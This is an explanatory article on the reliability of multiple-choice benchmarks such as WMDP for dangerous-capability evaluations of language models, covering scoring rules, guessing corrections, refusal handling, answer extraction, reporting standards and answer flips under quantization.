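# How reliable multiple-choice tests are for measuring dangerous capabilities in AI models

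## What a multiple-choice capability test is and what it decides

A language model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict what text comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models. Before a developer releases a new model, its staff or outside evaluators usually check whether the model could help someone cause serious harm, for instance by making a chemical weapon or attacking a power grid. Many of these checks, called dangerous-capability evaluations, include a multiple-choice test on biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. The evaluator gives the model hundreds of questions with four answer choices each and treats the percentage it gets right as evidence of how much hazardous knowledge it has. Developers then consider this score with other evidence when they rate the model's risk. For example, Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report*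 (2026) lists a chemistry score of 62.4% among the grounds for rating the chemical-weapons risk of Beam, a model that anyone can download, as "Limited".

### The parts of a question

A harmless question in the same form looks like this:

> At normal atmospheric pressure, which of these liquids boils at the lowest temperature?
>
> A. Water
> B. Ethanol
> C. Acetone
> D. Glycerol

The question text is the stem and the four answers are the options. Acetone boils at about 56 °C and ethanol at about 78 °C, so C is the key, the option the question's author marked correct. The other three are distractors, and some are more tempting than others. Someone who half remembers that alcohol evaporates quickly may well pick ethanol, but very few people will pick glycerol, a syrup that boils at about 290 °C. If all three distractors were as weak as glycerol, a person who had never heard of acetone could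 still get the question right by elimination.

### How a model picks a letter

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A single letter such as "C" is normally one token. After reading some text, the model computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary (Beam's has about 152,000), and that raw score is the token's logit. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, and means little by itself. To get probabilities, the software applies a function called softmax:

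probability of a token = exp(its logit) ÷ sum of exp(logit) over all tokens

The results are positive and add up to 1. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) explain the full calculation in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*. They maintain the Language Model Evaluation Harness, a free program that many evaluators use to run such tests.

Suppose the evaluator sends the boiling-point question with the word "Answer:" at the end, and the model gives the tokens A, B, C and D the logits 1, 3, 4 and 0. Their exponentials are 2.7, 20.1, 54.6 and 1.0, which add up to 78.4. Among the four letters, C has 69.6% of the probability, B has 25.6%, A has 3.5% and D has 1.3%. Other tokens in the vocabulary also get some probability, but this lowers the probabilities of all four letters by the same factor and doesn't change their order. The evaluator records C, which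 matches the key, and counts one right answer, the same score the model would get if it had put 99% on C.

### The WMDP benchmark

The chemistry questions that Reflection AI used come from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP. (A benchmark is a fixed set of questions on which anyone can score any model.) The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI assembled a consortium of academics, technical consultants and industry partners, who wrote WMDP at a cost of more than $200,000. It had 4,157 questions at launch, according to the Center's announcement, *The WMDP Benchmark*. The version now in use has 3,668, each with four options.

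Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) explain in *The WMDP Benchmark* why their question set tests proxies for hazardous knowledge. Developers' own tests of hazardous knowledge were mostly private, so outside researchers could not build on them, but a public list of questions about making weapons would itself help people make weapons. They therefore wrote questions about knowledge that comes before the hazardous knowledge, is closely related to it, or forms a component of it. For instance, a cyberweapon needs a payload, a trigger and a way of spreading, and a question can cover one of these without describing a working weapon. Experts removed any question they considered sensitive, two further experts checked each biology and chemistry question for sensitive content, and outside lawyers helped assess the set against US export controls.

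| Subset | Questions | Share | What the questions cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 1,273 | 35% | Virology with both good and bad uses, past bioweapons and bioterrorism, reverse genetics, enhanced pathogens, viral vectors, wider access to pathogens |
| Chemistry | 408 | 11% | General knowledge (127), synthesis (78), deployment (65), procurement (41), analysis (21), purification (19), avoiding detection (15), other (42) |
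| Cybersecurity | 1,987 | 54% | Finding weaknesses and building attacks (1,242), exploitation (272), background (271), what follows a break-in (182), reconnaissance (20) |

A single score over all 3,668 questions would mostly measure knowledge of computer attacks, which is a good reason to report the subsets separately, as Reflection AI does. Almost a third of the chemistry questions test general knowledge. A model could miss every chemistry question on avoiding detection and lose less than four percentage points on the chemistry score.

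Experiments can partly settle whether the proxy questions track the dangerous knowledge, and Li and colleagues ran one. They had removed 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish. They gave these to Zephyr-7B, a small open model, before and after trying to delete its hazardous knowledge. Both times, it scored about as well on the private questions as on the public ones. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because they tested only one model and only on biology.

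Besides measuring hazardous knowledge, WMDP is a benchmark for unlearning methods, which try to remove knowledge from a trained model. A good method should lower the WMDP score towards 25%, the level of blind guessing, without lowering scores on ordinary tests. Li and colleagues offer their own method, RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which adjusts a few of the model's layers so that hazardous text produces scrambled internal signals while ordinary text produces nearly the same signals as before. On Zephyr-7B, RMU cut the biology score from 63.7% to 31.2% and the cybersecurity score from 44.0% to 28.2%. The score on MMLU, a general test covering 57 subjects, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. But RMU removed more general knowledge than that total suggests, since the score on MMLU's virology questions fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, about the level of guessing. Li and colleagues did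 not try to unlearn chemistry, because they doubted that the safety benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability.

### Why evaluators like the format

Free-form answers are hard to mark because two answers can mean the same thing in different words, and the best automatic tools for recognising this are themselves language models, the kind of system being tested. Biderman and colleagues call this the Key Problem. A test with four fixed options avoids it because the marking program only has to compare the model's letter with the correct one.

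The format also takes little time and labor to run, for the same reason. Each letter is one token, so a single pass through the model gives the probabilities of all four, and the whole chemistry subset takes 408 passes. Inspect Evals' *WMDP*, a ready-made version in which the model writes its letter as text, runs a whole subset with one command. By contrast, Reflection AI's human trial for biology had 20 people without a science background each spend up to five hours writing a laboratory plan with a model's help. An expert marked every plan, and 17 of the 20 people scored zero.

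Scoring by probability also makes the test easy to repeat. When a model writes text, the software normally draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so two runs can give different answers. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that the probabilities stay fixed, apart from small numerical differences. It also notes that developers mostly score by probability during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. A model at that stage can continue a text but has not learned to hold a conversation, and may respond to a question with more questions. An evaluator can still test it, before a chat version exists, by checking which answer letter has the highest probability.

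Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal hides whatever the model knows. Models seldom refuse WMDP's questions because the questions are fairly mild. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) describes refusal rates on the chemistry questions as vanishingly small, and argues that a released model's score is therefore a lower bound on what the model could do without its safety training. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) records that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b refused 1.7% of the chemistry questions and 0.6% of the biology questions, while the other three models in that comparison refused none.

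### Correcting for guessing

Blind guessing earns 25% on four-option questions, so a raw score overstates what a model knows. The usual correction supposes that the model knows the answer to some share k of the questions and guesses evenly among the four options on the rest. Its expected score p is then k + (1 − k)/4. Solving for k gives

k = (p − 1/4) / (1 − 1/4)

After correcting for guessing among four options, a raw score of 70% becomes (0.70 − 0.25)/0.75, or 60%. On a 400-question test, this corresponds to a model that can answer 240 questions and guesses at the other 160. On average, it gets 40 of those right by luck, for a total of 280, or 70%.

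The assumption that a model either knows an answer or guesses blindly is crude. A model that could rule out water and glycerol in the example above, but couldn't tell ethanol from acetone, would get half of such questions right, and its corrected score would imply that it knew a third of them. The correction also doesn't make comparisons between two models more reliable, because it keeps their order and increases both the gap between their scores and the margin of error by a third. It does help in interpreting low scores. After unlearning, Zephyr-7B scored 31.2% in biology, about half its original 63.7%, but the corrected scores are 8% and 52%.

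The correction has to use the test's own random-guessing score, which is not always 1/4. *BEAKER* (2026), a benchmark for models that work in automated chemistry laboratories, has 300 picture questions, of which 56 have two options, 27 have three and 217 have four. Random guessing scores 30.42% on these questions on average, so a raw score of 70% corrects to 57%.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which a score would stay the same if the evaluator repeated the test with equivalent questions or settings. Validity is the degree to which the score supports the conclusion people draw from it. A test can be weak on one and still be fairly strong on the other.

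Biderman and colleagues show a clear case of poor reliability. They ran the same models on the harder part of ARC, a set of school science questions, with two styles of prompt. In one, the model sees all four lettered options and picks a letter. In the other, called cloze scoring, the model never sees the options together, and the evaluator measures the probability it assigns to each one as a continuation of the question. Mixtral-8x7B scored 81.3% with letters and 56.7% with cloze scoring. The questions are a sensible test of school science, but the score depends on a setting that many reports leave out. No fixed adjustment would correct for this, because GPT-NeoX-20B, an older model, did better with cloze scoring (38.0%) than with letters (26.6%).

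The opposite failure is a test that gives consistent scores without measuring knowledge. Test writers often make the correct option the longest one. If a chemistry test usually did this, a program that always picked the longest option would score far above 25% without knowing any chemistry, and it would get the same score on every run. Li and colleagues acknowledge a milder problem of this sort in WMDP. Many of the biology questions came from open-access papers that were probably in the models' training text, so a right answer may reflect memorisation rather than understanding.

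### Ruling out and ruling in

Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low WMDP score likely lacks the knowledge it would need to help with an attack. A model with a high score may still be unable to put its facts together into the sequence of steps that a weapon requires, and the test doesn't show whether it would give those facts to a user in a helpful form. The benchmark is therefore better suited to ruling out a capability than to showing that a model has it. Li and colleagues suggest a threshold score above which a model would go on to fuller evaluation, such as red teaming, in which biosecurity experts try to get dangerous help from it.

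The errors an evaluator should worry about depend on how the test is used. When the aim is to rule a capability out, the concern is anything that lowers the score of a model that has the knowledge, such as refusals or a prompt that doesn't suit the model. For example, GPT-NeoX-20B scored 26.6% on the ARC questions, which is statistically no better than guessing, so an evaluator could have concluded that it knew no science at this level. Cloze scoring gave 38.0%, which shows that it knew some. An evaluator claiming that a capability is present should worry instead about anything that raises the score without the model having the knowledge, such as telltale option lengths or questions that leaked into the training text.

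A low score may not last, either. When Li and colleagues applied RMU to another small model and then trained it further on hacking material, its cybersecurity score recovered. This matters most for models that anyone can download, because anyone can retrain them.

Most current models score too high for a developer to cite a low score as evidence that a model lacks dangerous knowledge. The open models in Reflection AI's comparison scored between 58.6% and 78.2% on WMDP's chemistry questions, or 45% to 71% after the correction for guessing. Reflection AI argues instead that Beam, which scored 62.4%, has no more of this knowledge than models people can already download. That argument relies on comparing scores, so the test must be consistent enough to measure the differences between them.

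## Turning a model's output into an answer

A scoring rule is the procedure that turns a model's probabilities or text into A, B, C or D. Changing the scoring rule alone moves some recent models' scores by 40 points or more, while the best and worst open models in Reflection AI's chemistry comparison are about 20 points apart. Evaluators commonly use four scoring rules. Letter scoring and cloze scoring use the model's probabilities. In the other two, the model writes a reply, either straight away or after some reasoning.

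### Comparing the probabilities of the letters

The boiling-point example used letter scoring. As a formula:

choice = the letter L among A, B, C, D with the highest P(L | prompt)

where P(L | prompt) is the probability that L is the next token. Softmax keeps the order of the logits, so a program can compare the four logits directly. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026), a study of how to choose among several models for each question, scores multiple-choice tests this way.

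Letter scoring always produces an answer, even when the model was unlikely to give one. *A Study on Large Language Models' Limitations in Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Khatun and Brown, 2024) tested 26 small open models by asking whether various statements were true, with four lettered options. For 17 of the models, the four letters together had almost no probability. The program still recorded a letter, and for 15 of those 17 models it recorded the same one for almost every statement.

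An evaluator should therefore record the total probability of the four letters along with the score. A total near zero may mean that the model doesn't understand the format or that the program is looking up the wrong token. Many models have one token for "C" and another for "C" with a space in front of it.

### Scoring the wording of each option

Cloze scoring, which hides the list of options from the model, needs a probability for each option's full text. Most options run to several tokens. The probability of the whole option is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the question and the tokens before it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

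log P(option | question) = log P(token 1 | question) + log P(token 2 | question, token 1) + … + log P(token n | question, tokens 1 to n − 1)

The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so each extra token lowers an option's total or leaves it unchanged. Suppose one option has 4 tokens and a total of −6, and another has 12 tokens and a total of −12. The short option is about 400 times as probable (e⁶ ≈ 403), so it is the answer if options are scored by their totals. Dividing each total by the number of tokens gives −1.5 for the short option and −1.0 for the long one, so the long option is the answer if they are scored by the mean.

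Summing the log-probabilities of an option's tokens measures how likely the model is to produce that text, which puts a long option at a disadvantage even if it is correct and naturally worded. Averaging them removes this disadvantage, but it can help an option that is long only because it contains a stock phrase, since the later words of a stock phrase are easy to predict.

Another drawback of dividing by tokens is that different models split the same text into different tokens. EleutherAI's *multiple choice normalization* explains that the Language Model Evaluation Harness divides by bytes instead (in English text, a byte is usually one character). It also describes a correction that subtracts the log-probability the model assigns to the option without the question, so that an option gets no credit for being a common phrase. This correction is often called PMI (pointwise mutual information)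 scoring.

To compare all four rules on the same pair of options, suppose also that the short option has 24 bytes and the long one has 36, as could happen with a chemical name that splits into many small tokens. Suppose their log-probabilities are −9 and −20 when the model is not given the question.

| Rule | Score of an option | 4-token option | 12-token option | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | log P(option \| question) | −6 | −12 | Short |
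| Mean per token | Sum ÷ number of tokens | −1.5 | −1.0 | Long |
| Mean per byte | Sum ÷ number of bytes | −0.25 | −0.33 | Short |
| PMI | Sum − log P(option without the question) | 3 | 8 | Long |

Researchers have not agreed on which scoring rule is best. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) describes the sum as the dominant convention for scoring by log-probability. *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias*, a 2026 conference paper, found that dividing by length often overcorrects and favours long options. It proposes a rule based on an explicit assumption about how long answers tend to be, and reports less length bias with this rule than with either the sum or the mean. An evaluator who uses cloze scoring can at least report both the sum and the per-byte mean, since both can be computed from the same run. Letter scoring avoids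 the problem because every answer is one token.

### Competition between wordings

Acetone is also called propanone. Suppose that after the boiling-point question a model gives "propanone" a probability of 0.25, "ethanol" 0.20 and "acetone" 0.15. The model has put a total of 0.40 on the right liquid, but cloze scoring records ethanol as its answer because "propanone" is not on the list of options. Researchers call this surface form competition.

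Nobody can list every synonym of every option, so the exact effect is hard to measure. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, derived a limit on it instead. Let M be the total probability of the listed options. Other wordings can then have at most 1 − M between them, and they cannot have changed the model's choice if

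1 − M < P(first choice) − P(second choice)

In their example, the first choice has a probability of 0.55 and the second has 0.35, so M is 0.90 and 0.10 is left over. Even if all of the remaining 0.10 belonged to synonyms of the second choice, that choice would reach only 0.45, still below 0.55. In the acetone example, the gap between the listed options is 0.05 and "propanone" alone has 0.25, so the condition fails.

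Showing the model the options is an easy way to raise M. With lettered options and one worked example in the prompt, M came close to 100% for all six models that Wiegreffe and colleagues tested. Accuracy rose with M for FLAN-T5 and text-davinci-003, which were trained to follow instructions, but OPT 30B and GPT-3 curie, which were trained only to predict text, were most accurate with the prompt that gave the lowest M.

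Accuracy depends on how the model ranks the options by probability, and M can rise without changing that ranking. If the probabilities of two options go from 0.02 and 0.01 to 0.60 and 0.30, M rises from 0.03 to 0.90, but the model's choice stays the same. In the MMLU experiments, showing the options without the question raised M from 0% to 67% on average, while accuracy stayed between 24% and 30%, close to guessing. Adding the question raised M by only 3 points and accuracy by about 12.

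For models that only predict text, Wiegreffe and colleagues recommend hiding the options and using a correction such as PMI. For models trained to follow instructions, they recommend lettered options and no correction. The advice seems sensible, but all six models they tested are now old, so an evaluator should check it on the model under test.

### Letting the model write its answer

A chat model can write a reply, and a program then extracts the letter of its answer, usually by searching for a pattern such as "the answer is" followed by a letter. The written reply is closer to what a user would see, and this method works when a developer gives outsiders access to a model's text but not its probabilities. However, the extraction step adds its own errors.

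Khatun and Brown checked 1,809 extracted answers by hand and found that their script had extracted 95% of them correctly. When they gave ChatGPT the same task, it extracted 66% correctly. A script that works for one set of models can do badly on another because models phrase their replies differently.

In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) told 36 models to end each reply with "Final answer:" and their answer. They then compared pattern-based scores with the verdicts of a judge model that agreed with human markers 97.5% of the time. On multiple-choice tests, the pattern-based score was almost exactly right for Gemma-3 27B but 23.8 points too low for Qwen-3 32B, which fell about 18 places in the ranking. Only 0.5 of those points came from replies in which the program found no answer. The other 23.3 came from answers it found but failed to match to the key.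 A low rate of extraction failures is therefore poor evidence that the scoring works, and someone needs to read a sample of the replies marked wrong.

Many evaluators now let the model reason before it answers. A typical prompt, from *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (2025), tells the model to think step by step and finish with "the answer is (X)". A program searches the reply for that phrase and takes the last match, since the model may discuss A and B before it settles on C. A second model reads the replies that contain no match. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), Berriche, Shalby and colleagues audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks and found one whose program took the first letter in the reply. On that benchmark, a model that wrote explanations instead of bare letters scored 48 points below comparable models.

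A model also needs enough tokens to finish its reasoning and give an answer. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) ran Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with different limits on reply length. With the model's reasoning mode on and a limit of 256 tokens, the reasoning used up the whole limit in every reply, and accuracy was 8.4%. In a separate series with that mode off, a 256-token limit cut off 59% of replies and accuracy was 51.6%, while a 1,024-token limit cut off 0.2% and accuracy was 93.2%. Evaluators can easily record the share of replies that hit the limit, and a score means little until that share is close to zero.

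Settings left over from older models can cause the same problem. RedSage-Bench, one of the benchmarks in the audit by Berriche and colleagues, stopped each reply at the first line break. Qwen3.6 puts a line break in its reasoning, so its replies ended before it gave an answer. When Berriche and colleagues let it finish and removed the reasoning before extraction, its score rose by 85.9 points. Another benchmark, SecEval, limited replies to five tokens, but GPT-5.4's provider required a limit of at least 16. Every request failed, and the program searched the error messages for answer letters, giving GPT-5.4 a score of 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, it scored 81.4%.

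### When the letter and the written answer disagree

Evaluators long assumed that the most probable letter was also the answer the model would write. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested this on six chat models. They told each model to give only a single letter, recorded the most probable letter at the first token, and then let the model write its reply. *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, added Gemma 7B. The table gives MMLU results for six of the seven models.

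| Model | Questions where the two answers differed | Accuracy, written answer | Accuracy, first-token letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 50.8% | 30.2% |

Chat models often begin with a refusal or a word such as "Sure", so the letter probabilities at the start of a response can be a poor guide to what the model writes next. Gemma, for example, usually repeated the word "Answer:" before giving its letter. Similar accuracy also does not imply similar answers. Mixtral's answers differed on 9% of the questions, but the differences mostly cancelled out, so its two scores differ by 0.4 points.

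In the follow-up study, Wang, Hu and colleagues also tested whether first-token letters or written answers were more consistent when the question changed slightly. They added typing errors, swapped letters within words, swapped words, and reordered the options. They measured consistency by the entropy of the answers over repeated runs, which is 0 if the model always gives the same answer and 1 if it splits evenly between two. With typing errors, Llama 2 7B had an entropy of 0.63 for first-token letters and 0.40 for written answers. Reordering the options had the largest effect, with entropies of 1.04 and 0.68. For Mistral 7B, whose two answers usually agreed, the entropy after reordering was 0.52 for both.

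Another test added the options "No correct answer", "Refuse" and "I don't know" to each question. First-token answers changed on nearly 70% of questions in the most affected model. Written answers changed less often, except again in Mistral, where both kinds of answer changed on about 25% of questions.

All of these models date from 2023 or early 2024, and larger ones already showed fewer mismatches. It would be reasonable to expect the problem to have faded since then. For some models it has become worse, probably because a model that reasons first has even less cause to begin its reply with a letter. Verma scored Qwen3-14B on the same 1,000 MMLU questions in four ways:

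| Prompt | Scoring rule | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Chat template, no worked examples | Written answer | 77.2% |
| Chat template, five worked examples | Written answer | 75.2% |
| Plain text, five worked examples | Probabilities of the options | 75.8% |
| Chat template | First-token letter | 21.1% |

A chat template is the set of markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply. Three of the scores are within two points of each other. The 21.1% score is worse than guessing. It comes from reading the letter probabilities at the start of a chat reply, where this model does not reliably put its answer. In repeat tests, the gap between written and first-token scores was 12.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.6 points for Mistral-7B. Verma did not find out why the gap varied so much.

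Berriche and colleagues found that the gap can go in either direction. On RedSage-Bench, Gemma-4 scored 86.6% by probability and 45.7% by written answer, while Qwen3.6 scored 59.2% and 85.9%. Eight of their ten models showed some gap, but the median was only 2.8 points. Most models would therefore have scored similarly under either rule, but an evaluator cannot tell in advance which ones would not.

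*The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) favours scoring by probability because it is repeatable and needs no extraction step. The paper also claims that this method reduces the influence of option order, but Wang, Hu and colleagues found the opposite in experiments on chat models whose first-token and written answers often disagreed.

Evaluators should run both rules on a sample of questions and count the disagreements. If there are many, someone should read the replies before anyone relies on either score. When the aim is to rule a capability out, the higher score deserves more weight, because a formatting problem can hide a model's knowledge but is unlikely to raise the score of a model without that knowledge far above guessing.

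### Refusals and unusable replies

Some replies contain no usable letter because the model refused, the request failed, or the program couldn't find an answer. Suppose a model answers 252 of 400 questions correctly and 108 wrongly, and the other 40 replies are unusable. Its score depends on what the evaluator does with the 40:

| Treatment | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 252 ÷ 400 | 63.0% |
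| Replace each with a random guess | (252 + 10) ÷ 400, on average | 65.5% |
| Leave them out | 252 ÷ 360 | 70.0% |

Recent papers use all three methods. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* counts unreadable answers as wrong, as does *More Accurate or More Efficient?* (2026), which also reports failed requests separately from replies without a usable answer. *ABCD* (2026) replaces unreadable answers with a random choice. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) excludes them on the grounds that they reflect real faults in the model, such as contradictory answers, but that seems more like a reason to count them as wrong.

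Whether unreadable replies are left out or counted as wrong hardly matters if they make up 1% of the total. But Berriche and colleagues describe a test on which Gemma-4 gave only 2 readable answers out of 1,000, both correct. The benchmark's own program left out the other 998 and reported a score of 100%. Counting them as wrong gives 0.2%. After Berriche and colleagues standardised the prompt and the extraction, Gemma-4 scored 70.9%, so neither earlier figure was close to what the model could do.

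The right fix for an unusable reply depends on its cause. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026) found that 8.2% of replies to a set of very hard questions were unusable, mostly because of empty outputs, failed requests and software errors. These failures are not evidence about what a model knows, so the evaluator should run those questions again. If the length limit cut off a reply, the evaluator should raise the limit.

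Refusals are harder to deal with. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* calls it conservative to count unreadable answers as wrong, which is fair when a test measures how good a model is. In a dangerous-capability test, it is the least cautious choice, because it treats a model that declined to answer as if it didn't know the answer. Leaving refusals out can also mislead, since a model will probably refuse the most hazardous questions, and the rest may be different in kind. Llama 2 7B, for instance, refused all 895 questions in MMLU's moral scenarios section. Its written answers scored zero, while first-token scoring still recorded a letter for every question.

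An evaluator can report the refusal rate and the lowest and highest scores the model could have received if it had answered the refused questions. If the 40 unusable replies in the example were all refusals, the score would range from 63%, if the model knew none of those answers, to 73%, if it knew all of them. When that range includes a threshold that matters, the evaluator can use letter scoring on the refused questions or test a version of the model without refusal training. On WMDP the range is usually narrow because models refuse few of its questions.

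### What a report has to state

Few evaluations state enough for someone else to reproduce the score. Berriche and colleagues looked for nine settings in each of their eight benchmarks, 72 in all, and could not reproduce 44 of them from the documentation alone. Omitting even a small detail can matter. Verma gave Qwen3-8B the same five worked examples in five different orders, and its MMLU score ranged from 35.8% to 69.8%. A "five-shot" score can therefore be hard to reproduce if the report doesn't give the examples and their order.

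A usable report covers at least the following:

| Setting | What to state |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, tokenizer and numerical precision; for a model reached over the internet, the date of the run |
| Questions | Benchmark version, subset, number of questions and how the evaluator sampled them |
| Prompt | Full text, including the chat template and any worked examples in order |
| Scoring rule | Letter, cloze, written answer, or written answer after reasoning |
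| Details for probability scoring | Token position, form of the letter token, any length correction, and total probability of the listed options |
| Details for written answers | Sampling method and seed, length limit, stopping rule, and share of replies that hit the limit |
| Extraction | Exact pattern or judge model, and its error rate on a hand-checked sample |
| Unusable replies | Number of refusals, failed requests and unreadable answers, and how each affects the score |
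| Averaging | Whether each question or each subset has equal weight |
| Software | Name and version of the test program and of the program that runs the model |

Developers who test for chemical or biological risks can also use *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard with 28 criteria in six categories. It exists because many published evaluations gave outsiders too little information to judge their quality. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applies the standard to three developers' reports from spring 2025.

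The evaluator should also keep the raw output for every question. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* stores the prompt, reply, extracted answer, answer key and option probabilities for each question and model. With such a record, someone who doubts the extraction rule or the treatment of refusals can recalculate the score without rerunning the model. If the questions are too sensitive to publish, the evaluator can still release the settings and totals, as Berriche and colleagues do, and show the full record to a trusted reviewer.

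## Testing whether small probability changes alter the answers

An evaluator who has saved the option probabilities can also check how easily a model's answers would change. Running the same question on a different computer, or on the same one while it handles other requests, can shift the probabilities slightly. Compressing the model to save memory shifts them more. The chosen letter usually stays the same, but when two options are almost equally probable, a tiny shift can change which one the model chooses. A flip is any change in the chosen option, whether it turns a right answer wrong, a wrong answer right, or one wrong answer into another.

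### How far the probabilities have to move

The top margin is the gap in probability between a model's first and second choice. Suppose a model gives these probabilities on two questions:

| Question | A | B | C | D | Top margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Clear | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.85 |

Total variation distance measures how far a set of probabilities has moved. It is half the sum of the absolute changes, which equals the amount of probability that has passed from some options to others. If 0.015 passes from A to B in the close question, both end up at 0.325. Each probability has changed by 0.015, so the total variation distance is 0.015, half the top margin.

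No smaller change can produce a tie. Let p stand for the probabilities before the change and q for those after it. Option a is the first choice before and option b is the first choice after. Since b has caught up with a, q(b) is at least q(a), and therefore

p(a) − p(b) ≤ [p(a) − q(a)] + [q(b) − p(b)]

The first bracket is the probability that a lost and the second is the probability that b gained. All the losses together add up to the total variation distance, and so do all the gains, so neither bracket can be larger than that distance. The left side is at least the top margin, because b was at best the second choice. Hence a flip requires

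total variation distance ≥ top margin ÷ 2

Felicio (2026) proved this condition in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* and checked it on real models. It held at all 2.76 million places in the test texts where a model's top token changed.

For the clear question, half the margin is 0.425, so almost half of all the probability would have to move to change the answer. Even a shift that large might not change it, because the effect depends on which options gain and lose probability. If 0.10 moves from D to C in the close question, the probabilities of A, B, C and D become 0.34, 0.31, 0.30 and 0.05. A is still first, although the shift is more than six times the minimum that could change the answer.

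The same thresholds can also be measured in logits. Raising B's logit by x multiplies its exponential by eˣ, so B ties with A when x equals the logarithm of the ratio of A's probability to B's. This is ln(0.34/0.31), or 0.09, for the close question and ln(0.90/0.05), or 2.89, for the clear one. Raising B's logit moves 0.020 of probability in the close question and 0.436 in the clear one, slightly more than the minimum in each case, because it takes probability from C and D as well as A.

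### Random noise and temperature

Small computing errors affect all the logits at once. A simple model draws an independent error for each logit from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1. The error in the gap between two logits then has a standard deviation of 0.1 × √2, or about 0.141.

In the close question, A's logit is 0.092 above B's, which is 0.65 standard deviations, so the error would put B ahead of A about 26% of the time. C starts 0.53 behind A and would overtake it less than once in 10,000 runs. In the clear question, the gap is about 20 standard deviations, so a flip would almost never happen. If a 400-question test had 40 close questions and 360 clear ones like these, the evaluator should expect about 10 flips, all among the close questions.

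Temperature is a setting that changes the probabilities of the options without changing their order. The software divides every logit by the temperature before it applies softmax. Dividing by a positive number keeps the logits in the same order, so the top option stays the same. The change in probabilities matters if the model draws its answer at random from them. At a temperature of 2, each probability becomes proportional to the square root of its original value.

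| Temperature | Probability of A, close question | Probability of A, clear question |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.995 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.64 |

If A is the correct answer to the clear question, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 lowers the model's expected accuracy with random draws from 0.90 to 0.64, while letter scoring marks the question right at both temperatures. The top margin also falls, from 0.85 to 0.49, so margins are comparable only when they come from the same temperature.

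Compression can have much the same effect. In *Sirius-Tiamat*, Khan and Tiwari (2026) deleted the top six of the 28 layers of Laya, a small model built to choose among named options. On questions like those in its training data, only 0.9% of its choices changed, but its calibration error, which is roughly the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, rose from 5.9% to 39.2%. Rescaling with a single temperature brought that error down to 3.6%. The deletion distorted the probabilities so badly that an evaluator who looked only at total variation would have expected far more changed answers.

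### Compressed models that keep their scores

The most common form of compression is quantization, which stores each of a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the memory a model needs to roughly a quarter. This matters for dangerous-capability tests because people who download an open model often run a compressed copy, and the developer may have tested only the original.

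Developers of compression methods normally compare benchmark scores to show that a compressed model is as good as the original. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) tested whether models with equal scores also give the same answers. They compressed Llama 2 and Yi chat models of 6 to 70 billion parameters with six quantization methods, then ran the original and compressed models on seven benchmarks, including MMLU. Accuracy generally changed by no more than 2 percentage points, but up to 13.6% of answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

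Their definition of a flip leaves out changes from one wrong answer to another. Including them would raise the MMLU figures by 43%, so a published rate of 10% would become about 14%. Flip rates from different papers are directly comparable only if the papers use the same definition.

Accuracy seems surprisingly stable given how many answers change, since any change to a right answer makes it wrong, while a wrong answer on a four-option question can change to the right option or to either of two other wrong ones. Top margins, the gaps in probability between a model's first and second choices, explain most of this stability. The table shows Dutta and colleagues' MMLU results, with the original models' margins and the effect of one 4-bit method.

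| Model | Mean top margin when right | Mean top margin when wrong | Right answers that changed | Wrong answers that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.715 | 0.493 | 12.8% | 19.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.720 | 0.435 | 8.7% | 16.9% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.758 | 0.434 | 5.0% | 13.2% |
| Yi 6B | 0.720 | 0.363 | 10.3% | 23.9% |
| Yi 34B | 0.824 | 0.469 | 6.0% | 19.4% |

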